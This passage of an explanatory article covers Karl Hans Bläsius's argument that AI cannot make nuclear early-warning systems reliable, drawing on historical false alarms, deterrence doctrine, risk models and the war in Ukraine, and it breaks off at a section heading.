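# Karl Hans Bläsius on AI, early-warning systems and accidental nuclear war

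## Who is Karl Hans Bläsius, and how did he come to this subject?

Karl Hans Bläsius is a German computer scientist and professor emeritus at Trier University of Applied Sciences who warns that a government could start a nuclear war because it believed a false alarm. He argues that when an early-warning system reports incoming missiles, neither people nor machines can reliably judge the report in the few minutes available, and that artificial intelligence (AI) cannot remove this danger. He uses the term *Atomkrieg aus Versehen* (accidental nuclear war) for any nuclear war that no side intended.

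A false alarm here means any report of an attack when there is none, whether the fault lies in a sensor, the hardware, the software or the operator. Bläsius does not think better engineering will eliminate false alarms. In *KI in militärischen Frühwarnsystemen* ("AI in military early-warning systems", 2021), he and his former doctoral supervisor, Jörg Siekmann, concluded that states should not respond to an early warning by firing before the reported missiles land, whether a person or a machine makes the decision. Their position makes sense only if one understands how deterrence works.

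### Deterrence and the few minutes

Deterrence between the great nuclear powers rests on second-strike capability, which means that a state can absorb a nuclear attack and still have the time and the nuclear weapons to destroy the attacker. Bläsius and his co-authors like to sum this up in the slogan that whoever shoots first dies second.

A state in that position has no obvious need to hurry, because it can wait to find out whether an alarm is real. The nuclear powers still built early-warning systems because, as Bläsius and Siekmann explain, governments wanted to be able to respond even if an attack threatened the second-strike capability itself. An alarm gives them time to launch their own missiles before the reported attack lands, which strategists call launch on warning.

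An early-warning system consists of the satellites, radars and computers that a nuclear power uses to detect an incoming missile attack. Intercepted communications may also provide data. Fusion centres combine and filter the data and pass the result to military and political command posts. Software does the early part of this work, sorting flying objects into types and computing their speed, altitude and heading, and Bläsius grants that people could not keep up without it. By 1983 NORAD, the American command centre for air and missile warning, already depended on about ten million lines of code.

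Officers then assess the alarm. If they cannot dismiss it, it moves through several alert levels and crisis meetings towards the head of state. In the United States, the president makes the final decision. Besides the sensor data, the assessors use context knowledge, such as the political situation and the opponent's likely intentions.

The time for a decision is so short because the other steps take up most of the missile's flight. An intercontinental missile flies for roughly half an hour. Detection, assessment and the call to the head of state take part of that, and the order must then reach the crews in time for them to launch before the warheads arrive. This leaves a few minutes for the decision itself. Medium-range missiles stationed in Europe fly for only minutes, which is one reason the subject gained attention in West Germany. Bläsius and Siekmann expect hypersonic missiles to shorten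 the decision time further, while additional sensors deliver more data to assess.

AI looks attractive here. *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025), from the London foreign-policy institute Chatham House, says that software that recognises patterns faster than people could give leaders more time to decide and to de-escalate. It also warns that an AI model could identify an attack where there is none. Bläsius accepts automation at the sensor stage but doubts that it can solve the problems of judgement that follow.

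No head of state is obliged to launch on warning. Staack, Bläsius and Schwalb (2022) point out in *Atomkriegsrisiko aus Versehen und Ukraine-Krieg* that, by accepted principle, a country with a secure second strike would hold back. But the decision lies with one person, and the paper gives several reasons why that person might not wait. An immediate counterstrike is easier to carry out, and does more damage, than one ordered after the impact. A leader who already expects an attack will tend to believe the alarm, and one whose country is in desperate trouble may have been considering nuclear weapons before the alarm came. The leader may also want to give the order personally, because after the impact he may be unable to give it and would have to trust others to do so. Most of what Bläsius has written on the subject is about the possibility that a leader will not wait, even though second-strike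 capability makes waiting rational.

### From theorem proving to invoices

Bläsius studied mathematics, physics and computer science at RWTH Aachen University, according to *Prof. Dr. Karl Hans Bläsius*, a short biography by the Bavarian digital research institute bidt. He has worked on AI since 1981, first in Karlsruhe and later in Kaiserslautern with Siekmann, according to Marischka (2026). Marischka's article, *Wahrscheinlichkeiten dauerhaft größer Null* ("Probabilities permanently above zero"), reviews Bläsius's latest book for the Informationsstelle Militarisierung (IMI), an anti-militarist research group in Tübingen.

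Siekmann matters to this story almost as much as Bläsius does, and his career shows that the warnings came from within computer science. He earned a doctorate in AI at the University of Essex in 1976, when few Germans worked in the field, and in 1983 Kaiserslautern appointed him to the first German professorship for computer science and artificial intelligence. He later helped found the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI). In 2019 the Gesellschaft für Informatik, the German society of computer scientists, named him one of the country's ten most influential AI researchers.

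Bläsius started in automated deduction, the writing of programs that prove theorems. In *Geschichten der Künstlichen Intelligenz in der Bundesrepublik*, a collection on the history of West German AI, Seising counts it among five areas that gained importance in West Germany in the 1970s and 1980s. A deduction program starts from given statements and applies rules of inference until it reaches the statement to be proved. If the given statements are true and the rules are sound, the conclusion is true. Bläsius took his doctorate under Siekmann in 1986.

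Some of this training shows in the 2021 article. Before discussing missile alarms, the article gives an example of certain knowledge, which needs no probability: if x is a child of y, and y is a child of z, then x is a grandchild of z. It contrasts this with the data behind an alarm, which are uncertain, vague and incomplete. A logician is perhaps quicker than most people to notice how rarely real-world information is as certain as the grandchild rule.

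Bläsius then worked in industry, at the electrical company AEG and at IBM, and held a post at Dortmund University of Applied Sciences and Arts. From 1990 to 2017 he taught knowledge-based systems, programs that reason from stored expert knowledge, at Trier. His research there was on document analysis, the automatic reading of paper documents, and according to bidt, start-up companies used the results.

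Real letters and invoices are untidy, and a document analysis program has to settle on one reading of them. Bläsius uses character recognition and automatic invoice processing as examples in the 2026 book. In the same part of the book, Marischka reports, he explains why a classifier that must miss nothing will also report things that are not there. An accounts department can tolerate such errors because a clerk corrects the misread invoice. Bläsius worries about a system in which nobody has time to make the correction.

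His background also has limits. He comes from older, rule-based AI, and in the book he declines to explain neural networks, the technology behind today's systems. He refers interested readers to the internet instead, and the footnotes include German Wikipedia. Like any university researcher, he also has limited insight into the military systems themselves. The public learned how they work mainly from American investigative reports and publications of the 1980s.

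### 1983 and the computer scientists' protest

Bläsius dates his work on early warning and accidental nuclear war to 1983. That year, NATO was about to station nuclear medium-range missiles and cruise missiles in West Germany, and millions of people there protested with petitions, blockades and human chains. President Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a plan for missile defence from space. Doctors, teachers, psychologists and natural scientists set up peace groups within their professions, as Streibl describes in *Das Forum InformatikerInnen für Frieden und gesellschaftliche Verantwortung (FIfF) e.V* (2009).

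Computer scientists had a particular reason to join in, because the machinery came from their field. In the summer of 1983 they launched an appeal titled "Computer scientists warn of the programmed nuclear war", and several thousand people in the profession signed it. Five professors of computer science, physics and law, including Siekmann, then went to the Federal Constitutional Court to challenge West Germany's part in preparing, building and running an early-warning and decision system for nuclear war on its soil. Hügel (2012) retells the case in *Atomkrieg aus Versehen*.

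In their view, NATO wanted to be able to answer a strike by Soviet missiles such as the SS-20 within the missiles' flight time of a few minutes. An error in the system could therefore set off a Western "counterstrike" against an attack that never happened. The Warsaw Pact would then retaliate, and the explosions would devastate West Germany. The professors argued that the government violated their constitutional right to life by helping to run such a system, and that living under the permanent threat of an unreliable machine also violated human dignity and liberty.

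In October 1984 the professors added more material, including faults in military chips made by Texas Instruments and figures according to which assessors at the middle decision level dealt with a false alarm almost every day. They pointed out that the defence minister, Manfred Wörner, had failed to notice false statements in a report on one of his own generals, and asked whether an early-warning system could mislead an American president in the same way. They also brought up Reagan's joke into a microphone that the bombing of Russia would begin in five minutes.

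The judges refused to hear the case, without finding that the systems were safe. They wrote in 1984 that a court needs more than wholly indefinite assumptions about the size and likelihood of a risk before it can find a violation of basic rights. Here both depended heavily on the decisions of a foreign sovereign state in a changing world, and no reliable method existed for establishing them in advance. Bläsius has faced the difficulty of measuring this danger ever since. In the 2026 book he replies that an event whose probability stays permanently above zero is certain to happen at some point. That is correct if the yearly risk never drops below some fixed level, however small. But it doesn't show when the event will happen, and how near the danger was is one of the things the judges had found impossible to establish.

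Bläsius, who was still working on his doctorate, was not a party to the complaint, but it already contained the core of what he has argued since. The professors maintained that, with such short approach times, it was technically and humanly impossible to tell a real attack from an apparent one. The 2021 article makes much the same argument, with AI as the technology in question.

On 2 June 1984 computer scientists met in Bonn and founded FIfF, the computer professionals' forum for peace and social responsibility. They modelled it on an American association, Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, and Joseph Weizenbaum, the German-American computing pioneer turned critic, attended as one of that association's representatives. Accounts differ somewhat on how much the fear of automated early warning contributed to the founding. Kreowski and Lye (2021), in *Künstliche Intelligenz zieht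 in den Krieg*, call the impending use of such systems in Europe a main reason for it, because warning times were short, large software was full of errors, and many specialists connected the two. Hügel likewise begins the history of FIfF with the constitutional complaint. Streibl gives a broader motive, the growing entanglement of computing with armaments, and quotes an early newsletter that also promised attention to job losses and state control. Early warning was probably the clearest example of a wider concern. A team in Kaiserslautern produced the first newsletters.

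In February 1987 Bläsius and Siekmann presented the subject to their colleagues in a sixteen-page article in the journal *Informatik-Spektrum*, *Computergestützte Frühwarn- und Entscheidungssysteme* (1987) ("Computer-aided early-warning and decision systems"). Siekmann had used the same main title for a 1984 report on the state of the complaint, so the article evidently continued that work in a scholarly setting. The same volume included an essay by David Parnas, the software engineer who had resigned from an SDI advisory panel. Parnas argued that nobody could test the SDI software adequately, so it could not be expected to work properly the first time it was needed. He did not object to missile defence as such. Critics at the time estimated that this program, too, would run to ten million lines, a figure FIfF-Kommunikation (2011) calls almost unbelievable.

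### The websites and the later writing

The public lost interest in accidental nuclear war after the Cold War, although Kreowski and Lye remark that the danger has not changed since the 1980s. Bläsius responded with a website, "Atomkrieg aus Versehen", which collects information on the subject and shares its name with an initiative. The site was running by early 2021. His author page at the American news site Common Dreams, *Karl Hans Bläsius*, calls him its founder, but he has called himself a "co-initiator", and he and Siekmann have written that they set it up and maintain it with several colleagues.

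Two of the people involved set the initiative apart from the peace groups of 1983. Michael Staack teaches international relations at the armed forces' university in Hamburg, and Reiner Schwalb is a retired brigadier general who served as German defence attaché in Moscow. Four days after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Staack and colleagues published their short paper on what the war meant for the risk of accidental nuclear war. It called for de-escalation and for contact between Russian and American military leaders. Bläsius also runs a second site, "KI-Folgen" ("Consequences of AI").

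His main publications on early warning, in order:

- 1987: the *Informatik-Spektrum* article with Siekmann.
- 2019: two short pieces with Siekmann for *Behördenspiegel*, a newspaper for the public sector, one on cyberattacks against early-warning systems and one on AI in them.
- 2020: a longer paper with Siekmann, again under the title of 1987.
- February 2021: *Unintended nuclear war*, three pages in English in the journal *KI – Künstliche Intelligenz*, condensed from the paper of 2020. The authors dedicated it to the UN treaty banning nuclear weapons, which had just entered into force.
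- Late 2021: the article on AI in military early-warning systems, in FIfF's own journal.
- 2022: the paper on the war in Ukraine, and an edited volume.
- December 2024: "Atomkrieg aus Versehen?", in IMI's *Atomwaffen* (2024), a magazine issue on nuclear weapons.
- February 2026: the book *Künstliche Intelligenz und Krieg*.

*Künstliche Intelligenz und nukleare Bedrohungen* ("Artificial intelligence and nuclear threats"), edited by Bläsius, Schwalb and Staack (2022), is a volume of only about seventy pages. Bläsius and Siekmann open it with a chapter on AI in early warning, and Bläsius adds one on the risk and consequences of an accidental war. Other contributors include the politicians Hans-Peter Bartels (Social Democrats), Katja Keul (Greens) and Alexander Müller (Free Democrats), and Wolfgang Richter, a retired colonel, who writes on prevention. The book ends with the editors' paper on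 Ukraine.

*Künstliche Intelligenz und Krieg* (*Artificial Intelligence and War*), which Springer published on 24 February 2026, is much more ambitious. Its subtitle concerns the risks that arise when people lose control. The book has 247 pages and ten main chapters, each opening with a short summary, and Siekmann wrote one of the forewords. Bläsius begins with an almost textbook-like account of symbolic AI, which uses explicit rules, then covers generative AI, disinformation, cyberweapons, autonomous weapons and the possibility of a superintelligence. He returns to accidental nuclear war throughout and brings up launch on warning several times.

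Marischka recommends the book, though he finds it repetitive and under-edited and notes that Bläsius cites mostly older men of high military or academic rank. He says it sometimes seems stuck in the 1980s. He means this partly as praise, because people then knew that things could go wrong at any moment, and he thinks most have since pushed the thought aside. He thinks the central passage is perhaps the one late in the book, in two sections of the ninth chapter on the threat to Europe and the course of confrontation. There Bläsius argues that rearmament will drive every side to automate more of its decisions, and that people will be less and less able to check them.

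## What do past false alarms and the war in Ukraine show?

Bläsius's fears about rearmament rest on an older argument about past alarms. His articles with Siekmann rely on four. Two were false alarms in early-warning systems, in 1960 and 1983. The other two were mistaken warnings, to the public in 2018 and to a military base in 2020, and they support his case much less than he suggests.

### The four alarms

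On 5 October 1960 the American early-warning system reported several missiles heading for the United States. The crew decided that the alarm must be false, because the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York at the time. For Bläsius this shows how knowledge of the context can correct the sensors. His account is basically right, though Khrushchev was there for the UN General Assembly, not on a state visit as Bläsius says. A new radar station at Thule in Greenland had picked up the moon rising over Norway, and most accounts credit Roy Slemon, the Canadian deputy commander of NORAD, with asking where Khrushchev was.

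Bläsius and Siekmann give the familiar account of 26 September 1983. A satellite indicated that five American missiles were heading for the Soviet Union. It seemed to be working properly, so regulations required the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, to pass the warning on. Petrov thought the Americans were unlikely to attack with only five missiles. He decided that the warning was probably a false alarm, and so prevented a nuclear exchange.

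Pavel Podvig, who runs an independent research project on Russia's nuclear forces, gives a different account in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (2025). He writes that Petrov could not have kept the warning to himself, because the computers automatically sent it to the command centre of the early-warning army and apparently on to the General Staff. Petrov's assessment followed. He also had more to go on than the number of missiles, since his crew could look at the satellite's pictures, which did not confirm a launch. The system had entered service only nine months earlier, and its reliability was still in question. A commission reportedly found that the software had misread the signal in difficult lighting.

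Podvig thinks that if Petrov had believed the alarm, others would probably have recognised it as false. Even if they hadn't, they could not have launched straight away, because in peacetime the Soviet command system was physically incapable of carrying out a launch order until the leadership activated it with a "preliminary command". The General Staff would then normally have waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. Soviet planners had considered launch on warning years before and rejected it. Podvig therefore considers a catastrophic outcome "extremely unlikely". He relies mostly on memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories because hardly any documents are available, so it is somewhat uncertain how the leaders would have behaved that night. Still, the claim that one man prevented a nuclear war goes beyond the evidence.

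Podvig's account conflicts with Bläsius's version of the story, though perhaps not with his conclusion. If Podvig is right, the Soviet Union was fairly safe that night because its procedures did not require anyone to act on an alarm, which is roughly what Bläsius wants from every nuclear power.

On 13 January 2018, people in Hawaii received a phone alert saying that a ballistic missile was on its way and that this was not a drill. No sensor had reported anything. An employee of the state's emergency management agency sent the alert after mistaking the agency's exercise for a real attack. The agency took 38 minutes to send a correction.

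In December 2020, American sensors correctly detected the launch of missiles by a Russian submarine during an exercise. The command post at Ramstein, the American air base next to Kaiserslautern, told people to take cover. The all-clear followed once the military had established that the missiles were no threat to the area.

Bläsius and Siekmann mention these two incidents to explain why the public hears so little about false alarms. These occur regularly, they write, but people usually learn of them decades later, or when one is sent to many recipients by mistake. Neither incident is really an example of this, because in Hawaii there was no early-warning alarm to leak out, and the missiles that led to the Ramstein alert were real.

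### How often do alarms happen?

There is better evidence that early-warning systems repeatedly produce false alarms. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) models the danger mathematically, and its *Appendix and Supplement* gives American figures. Between 1977 and 1983, officers held 43 to 255 conferences a year to evaluate unclear signals. The higher figure is about five a week, which fits the professors' 1984 claim that assessors dealt with a false alarm almost every day. Very few signals reached the next level, a threat assessment conference, which met either twice a year or not at all. Barrett and colleagues know of no American alarm that reached the level above, the missile attack conference, at which the president would decide whether to launch.

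Bläsius and Siekmann add that many past alarms reported a massive attack, and at least a few did. According to the Arms Control Association, on 3 June 1980 a military assistant woke President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, and told him that 2,200 Soviet missiles were in the air. Brzezinski was a minute away from calling Carter to recommend retaliation when he heard that the alarm was false. The association blames attack-simulation software that had somehow got into the live system. Other histories attribute a similar alarm in November 1979 to that cause, and the June 1980 alarm to a faulty computer chip.

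According to Podvig, the Soviet Union also mistook training for a real attack in January 1978. The commander of a radar station in the Far East wanted to show the station to a visiting party official, and ran its combat computer in training mode without telling his superiors. The General Staff received an alarm about a Chinese missile attack, which the army's command centre called off about seven minutes before the supposed impact.

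The American counts of false alarms stop in 1983. Bläsius expects many more false alarms, because more states now have nuclear weapons and are building early-warning systems, and because drones, satellites and burning space debris add to the objects that sensors can misidentify. That is plausible, but newer equipment may also have made false alarms rarer, and there is too little public information to tell which effect is stronger.

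### A coincidence at the wrong moment

Bläsius worries more about when alarms occur than about how many there are. He and Siekmann argue that in peacetime, assessors who are in doubt will assume an alarm is false. In a crisis, another event may happen at about the same time as the alarm, and people look for causes. If they find a plausible connection between the two, they are likely to believe the alarm, even if the timing was a coincidence.

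Something similar happened during the Cuban missile crisis. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan describes how operators at a radar station in New Jersey reported on the morning of 28 October 1962 that a missile from Cuba was about to hit Florida. They had been running a test tape of such a launch when a satellite came over the horizon, and they confused the two. The predicted time of impact passed without an explosion.

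American procedures made such a coincidence more dangerous. Barrett and colleagues quote Bruce Blair, an expert on nuclear command, as saying that NORAD gave equal weight to infrared satellites, ground radar and strategic intelligence. Positive indications from any two of the three were enough to report an attack with high confidence. In a severe crisis, intelligence could already be one of the two, so a false alarm from a single sensor could be enough. NORAD also considered treating the unexplained failure of a sensor as a sign of attack, because saboteurs might have caused it. So the kind of knowledge that helped the crew dismiss the alarm in 1960 can count as evidence of an attack when relations are bad enough.

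According to Podvig, Soviet officers dismissed alarms because they expected a nuclear war to follow a long crisis or a conventional war, so an attack out of the blue seemed implausible. They also knew that their equipment was unreliable. In the mid-1970s a malfunction sent an order to go on alert to about thirty command centres of the missile forces, and only one of them obeyed. But when a conventional war is already under way, officers can no longer dismiss an alarm because it came out of the blue.

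### Luck or safeguards?

Bläsius and Siekmann write that the world escaped an accidental nuclear war several times only through great luck. Sagan comes fairly close to this view. He found that the American nuclear record fitted Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents" better than the theory that well-run organisations can handle dangerous technology safely. Perrow's theory holds that complex systems with tightly linked parts will sooner or later fail in ways nobody foresaw. The French strategist Bruno Tertrais disagrees. In a 2017 article, "On the Brink—Really?", he examined several dozen alleged close calls and concluded that prudence and working safeguards explain the outcome better than luck does.

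Podvig is somewhere in between. He gives the safeguards most of the credit for the Soviet record, but he thinks nuclear command systems look susceptible to normal accidents and that nobody can eliminate the danger.

A near miss is evidence for both sides, because it shows that a false alarm can come close to causing a launch and also that somebody stopped it. Barrett and colleagues illustrate this in their model with p, the chance that leaders would launch if a mistaken alarm reached them. With no cases to go on, they assume that every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally likely, so the average is one half. After one case in which the leaders held back, the probability density becomes 2(1 − p), with an average of one third. After n such cases, the average is 1/(n + 2).

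Barrett and colleagues count one case for times of low tension. In January 1995 a Russian radar detected a Norwegian research rocket, and President Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase to consult the military leadership. Podvig thinks Yeltsin probably hadn't, and cites evidence that someone demonstrated the briefcase to him the day after the launch. If Podvig is right, the case no longer counts and the average goes back up to one half, while the estimate of how often alarms reach a leader should go down. For crises, which concern Bläsius most, Barrett and colleagues found no applicable case and left the average at one half. This is open about the missing evidence, but it leaves an important number in the model close to a placeholder.

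The model's median estimate of the chance of an accidental nuclear war between the United States and Russia was about 0.9% a year, with a 90% interval from 0.02% to 7%. The research group Rethink Priorities combined several approaches and estimated the chance of any nuclear war between the two countries, including a deliberate one, at about 0.38% a year.

### Is it certain to happen eventually?

Bläsius's claim that a probability permanently above zero means certainty in the end sounds like a way round all these doubts. If the probability is p in every year, and the years are independent of each other, then the chance of at least one accidental nuclear war within n years is

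1 − (1 − p)^n

At 1% a year, the chance is about 39% over 50 years and 63% over 100, and it approaches 100% as n grows. The result is only as reliable as the estimate of p. Using the two ends of the interval from Barrett and colleagues, the chance over 50 years is either about 1% or about 97%.

The claim also requires that the yearly risk not fall too quickly. Suppose the risk is 1% in the first year and halves every year after that, so it never reaches zero. The yearly risks add up to 1% + 0.5% + 0.25% and so on, which never exceeds 2%. The chance that the war ever happens cannot be greater than this sum, so the war will most likely never happen.

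If each year's risk is independent of the others, a nuclear war is certain in the long run only if the yearly risks add up to infinity or one of them reaches 100%. A constant risk meets this condition, and so does one that falls slowly enough, such as 1% in the first year, half of that in the second, a third of 1% in the third and so on. But in that example the chance of a war would take nearly 10^30 years to reach 50%, so mathematical certainty may have no practical meaning.

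*Nuclear war as a global catastrophic risk* states that a very low but "nondecreasing" yearly likelihood leads to near certainty over enough years. Bläsius omits the condition that the likelihood must not decrease, as does Conn (2016), who writes in *Accidental Nuclear War* that an accident is "bound to occur eventually".

Bläsius and Siekmann expect the risk to rise strongly over the coming years and decades, because they think climate change will cause more political crises and early-warning systems will become too complex to master. If they are right, Bläsius's conclusion follows, but it then depends on this forecast, and the mathematics adds little. Governments could also reduce the risk or abolish the weapons, in which case the risk would not be permanent.

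### The war in Ukraine

In February 2022, the conditions that Bläsius considers most dangerous returned to Europe. On 24 February, President Putin threatened that anyone who interfered would face consequences such as they had never experienced in their history. On 27 February, Russia put its "deterrence forces", which include nuclear weapons, on high alert. Staack, Bläsius and Schwalb (2022) responded to these two events in particular in *The Risk of Accidental Nuclear War and the War in Ukraine*, the English version of their paper of 28 February.

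The paper describes this alert as more dangerous than one during the annexation of Crimea in 2014, partly because of the sanctions. In the German text, Staack and colleagues compare such alerts to risky manoeuvres in traffic. Drivers who get away with one may take greater risks until there is a serious accident. The comparison is good, but it is doubtful that the 2014 alert took place, since Putin said in 2015 only that he had been ready to put the nuclear forces on alert over Crimea.

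The paper's main concern is whether a leader in such a war would wait if an alarm came in. It gives four reasons why he might not. One is the advantage of striking back at once, which looks weaker for Russia in light of Podvig's history. One Soviet document suggests that planners expected only about 15% of their mobile launchers to survive an attack, but thought these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States. They did not feel they had to use their missiles or lose them. The war in Ukraine is more relevant to two of the other reasons. It plainly made Russian leaders more likely to expect an attack, and a serious defeat could have driven them to consider nuclear weapons anyway.

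Cyberattacks can also cause confusion. Staack and colleagues expected that Western arms deliveries and sanctions could provoke serious ones. Hacker groups or individuals might be responsible, but usually nobody can establish who carried out an attack, so the states in the conflict would probably blame each other. An early-warning error during such attacks would be more dangerous, because the people assessing it could easily connect it to them. Shipler (2022) also warned in April that mutual suspicion made a miscalculation more likely, and wrote that some experts considered Russia's early-warning systems vulnerable to errors.

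Horovitz and Arndt (2022), in *Russlands diffuse Nuklearrhetorik im Krieg gegen die Ukraine*, were calmer about the Russian threats, which they saw as a strategy to deter Western intervention, discourage support for Ukraine and gradually blackmail Kyiv. Because Russia appeared to be acting cautiously, they thought nuclear use remained unlikely, though they did not rule it out. Their argument concerns deliberate use, but even a threat that Putin makes purely for effect may lead the people who assess an alarm to expect an attack.

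In May 2024 Ukrainian long-range drones struck early-warning radars at Armavir in southern Russia. Theodore Postol, an American nuclear weapons expert, told the Slovak outlet Standard that such attacks had put the world on the brink of disaster, because Russia has no capable satellite warning to fall back on (*The US anti-missile system would not intercept a single Russian nuclear warhead*). His concern has some basis, since Barrett and colleagues cite an older account of Russian doctrine in which Russia, in a crisis, could consider a first strike after an attack on key parts of its early-warning system.

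Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. It knew who had sent the drones, and the Armavir station faces south, while American land-based missiles would come over the Arctic. Submarine missiles could come from the south, but in the model by Barrett and colleagues, Russian leaders have practically no time to decide in that case anyway, compared with about 16 minutes for land-based missiles. It would be more worrying if a radar failed for no apparent reason while another sensor was reporting missiles.

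Russia has also changed what it says about launch on warning. Its 2020 doctrine reserved the right to use nuclear weapons if Russia had reliable data that ballistic missiles were attacking it or its allies. In November 2024 Russia extended this to reliable data on a "massive launch (take-off) of air and space attack means". Podvig takes this as a clear sign that Russia might launch on the basis of early-warning data alone. But he also thinks the wording may be meant mainly to make an attacker uncertain, and the basic procedures have probably stayed the same. If the procedures have changed, his reassuring account of 1983 is less relevant to the present.

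Bläsius has since turned from the immediate crisis to the longer trend towards confrontation and rearmament in Europe. In Marischka's reading of the 2026 book, this trend raises probabilities that may be small and makes it extremely unlikely that governments will agree to slow down. That would also explain why Bläsius does not expect the yearly risk to fall on its own.

Nobody has used a nuclear weapon since the invasion, but this is weaker evidence of a low risk than it may seem. Even if the risk had been as high as 5% a year, the chance of getting through four years without a nuclear war would have been 81%. Fifty years without a nuclear war is somewhat stronger evidence. It is hard to reconcile with a risk of 10% a year, which would leave only about a 0.5% chance of getting through that period. The chance would be 61% at a risk of 1% a year and 95% at 0.1%, so the record does little to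 distinguish between those two risks.

It would help to know how many serious false alarms there have been since 2022. If Russian and American officers dismissed several during the war, that would be good evidence that the safeguards work even in a crisis. If there were none, the coincidence Bläsius fears has not happened yet. Many incidents from the Cuban missile crisis and the early 1980s became public only decades later, and it may take as long to learn of any since 2022.

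## Why does he think AI cannot make early warning safe?

Moonrise over Norway, attack-simulation software and a faulty chip have all caused false alarms. Bläsius accepts that AI could avoid some mistakes of this sort, but he argues that no alarm would be reliable enough to justify launching missiles, however good the software is.

### The pressure to automate

Bläsius and Siekmann expect armed forces to hand more and more of the work to software, because the amount of data keeps growing while the time to examine it shrinks. The software then has to make some decisions by itself and prepare others for people to make. Their argument applies whether or not the software is called intelligent.

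*AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, supports this point, although it rejects the popular fear of AI launching nuclear weapons. It says that defenders traditionally had roughly 15 to 30 minutes to verify an attack and weigh a response, and that hypersonic glide weapons reduce this to less than ten. These weapons can manoeuvre around sensors, so defenders detect them later, though they are not much faster than intercontinental missiles.

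### Uncertain, vague and incomplete data

Bläsius and Siekmann explain the three defects of alarm data with everyday examples. An uncertain rule holds only with some probability. For example, the person using a car is usually its owner, but the owner may have lent it to a son or daughter, or may be a company. Similarly, a radar echo that looks like a missile may come from a flock of birds.

The statement that a heavy car needs a lot of fuel is vague because "heavy" and "a lot" have no fixed limits. A program can give such a statement any value between 0 and 1 instead of calling it true or false. The brightness and size of a sensor signal are vague in the same way.

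When data are incomplete, a program has to assume what is typical. It may conclude that a bird can fly, which is wrong if the bird is an ostrich. In early warning, data may be incomplete because a steerable missile evades a sensor or the attacker uses electronic warfare to prevent detection. Assessors therefore cannot count on checking an alarm against several independent sources.

AI researchers have developed methods for such data. A program can attach probabilities to its rules and combine them, or assume the typical case and withdraw that assumption if a contradiction turns up. Its conclusions then also hold only with some probability. If a wrong assumption leads to no contradiction, the program cannot detect the mistake. An undetected mistake seems especially likely in a crisis, when a false alarm may fit all the program's other information.

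Context knowledge has the same defects. To dismiss an alarm as the American crew did in 1960, software would have to take politics into account, and the data it needs for that are at least as doubtful as the sensor readings. If it ignores politics, every false alarm is dangerous, even in peacetime. Bläsius and Siekmann mention Preview, a project that the German armed forces started in 2018 to predict crises and wars from internet sources, databases and secret intelligence. They know of no connection with nuclear early warning, but members of a crisis meeting might have access to such a system. If it predicted a war just as an alarm came in, they might take the alarm much more seriously.

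This part of the argument is weaker than it may seem, because self-driving cars also have to cope with uncertain, vague and incomplete data, and according to Marischka, Bläsius has great hopes for them. It matters how often the software is wrong and how much damage a mistake does.

### Recall and precision

The 2026 book discusses such errors in a passage on recall and precision. Recall is the share of real cases that a classifier finds, and precision is the share of its reported cases that are real. A classifier typically gives each object a score and reports it if the score is above a threshold. A lower threshold catches more real cases but also produces more false alarms. Better software can improve both measures at once, but somebody still has to choose the threshold, and a government afraid of missing an attack will choose a low one.

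Precision also depends on how rare the real cases are, and a nuclear attack is extremely rare. The following example is illustrative and not Bläsius's own. Suppose a system makes one assessment a minute and wrongly reports an attack once in every 100,000 assessments. A year has 525,600 minutes, so there will be about 5.3 false alarms a year. Suppose also that a real attack comes once a century and that the system detects it 99% of the time, which makes 0.0099 real alarms a year. The share of alarms that are real is then

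0.0099 / (0.0099 + 5.256) ≈ 0.2%

Now suppose that relations between the two countries get worse, and the assessors expect an attack a hundred times more strongly, so once a year. They will then put the share of real alarms at

0.99 / (0.99 + 5.256) ≈ 16%

The sensors are the same as before. Even if the assessors are right about the danger, about five in six alarms are false. If they are wrong, the share of alarms that are real is still 0.2%, and they overestimate it by a factor of about eighty. A mistaken war forecast from a system like Preview could cause this error without providing any information about the missiles.

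Better technology would help a lot, though. If attacks come once a century, an alarm is as likely to be real as false when the system makes one false report in about 53 million assessments. That error rate is more than 500 times lower than in the example, but a second sensor might be enough. If two sensors each make one false report in 100,000 assessments, and their errors are independent, both will be wrong in the same minute only about once in 19,000 years. An alarm from both would have a more than 99% chance of being real.

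The danger depends on whether the sensors' errors are independent, and Bläsius and Siekmann are right to doubt that assessors can always get independent confirmation. For example, the same simulation software could feed a false attack into the data from both sensors. If just one in a thousand false alarms affected both sensors, the probability that a joint alarm is real would fall to about 65%. Requiring both sensors to detect an attack also lowers recall, because a missile that evades one of them will not cause an alarm.

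A state with a secure second-strike capability can tolerate lower recall, meaning more missed attacks, because it can still retaliate after one. A state that relies on launch on warning has more reason to accept alarms from a single source, because it cannot tolerate missing an attack.

### What nobody can test

Engineers usually make a technology reliable by trial and error. In their 2021 English-language article, Bläsius and Siekmann give the example of a Tesla that mistook a truck's tarpaulin for open road and had a serious accident, after which the manufacturer corrected the fault. No one can learn from a nuclear war in this way, so they conclude that early-warning systems can be tested only in simulations.

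This is somewhat too strong. Missile tests and exercises show whether the sensors can detect a launch, as they did before the Ramstein alert in 2020, and every false alarm provides data on what false alarms look like. But nobody can rehearse a real attack during a real crisis. Marion Messmer of Chatham House similarly argues that, because there is little data from nuclear crises, developers would have to train a system on other crises, which would make it more likely to miss or misinterpret the signals in a nuclear one.

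Messmer also distinguishes rule-based systems from neural networks. A rule-based system follows the same rules each time, so people can reproduce its decisions. A neural network recognises patterns, and it is difficult to understand how it reached a decision or, in some cases, to reproduce it. Bläsius's book doesn't explain how neural networks work, and Marischka thinks this was probably the right choice.

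Most of Bläsius's argument probably doesn't depend on how neural networks work. Any classifier that works with doubtful data will make mistakes, and the arithmetic of rare events is the same for all of them. That is enough to show that the risk is not zero. To show how large it is, the book would need to explain how often neural networks make mistakes and whether those mistakes coincide. For example, two networks trained on similar data may fail on the same unfamiliar signal, so the second would add little protection. AI Frontiers adds that an opponent could manipulate an AI system's input data, and that developers have found it very hard to make systems resist this.

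### Do people have to believe the machine?

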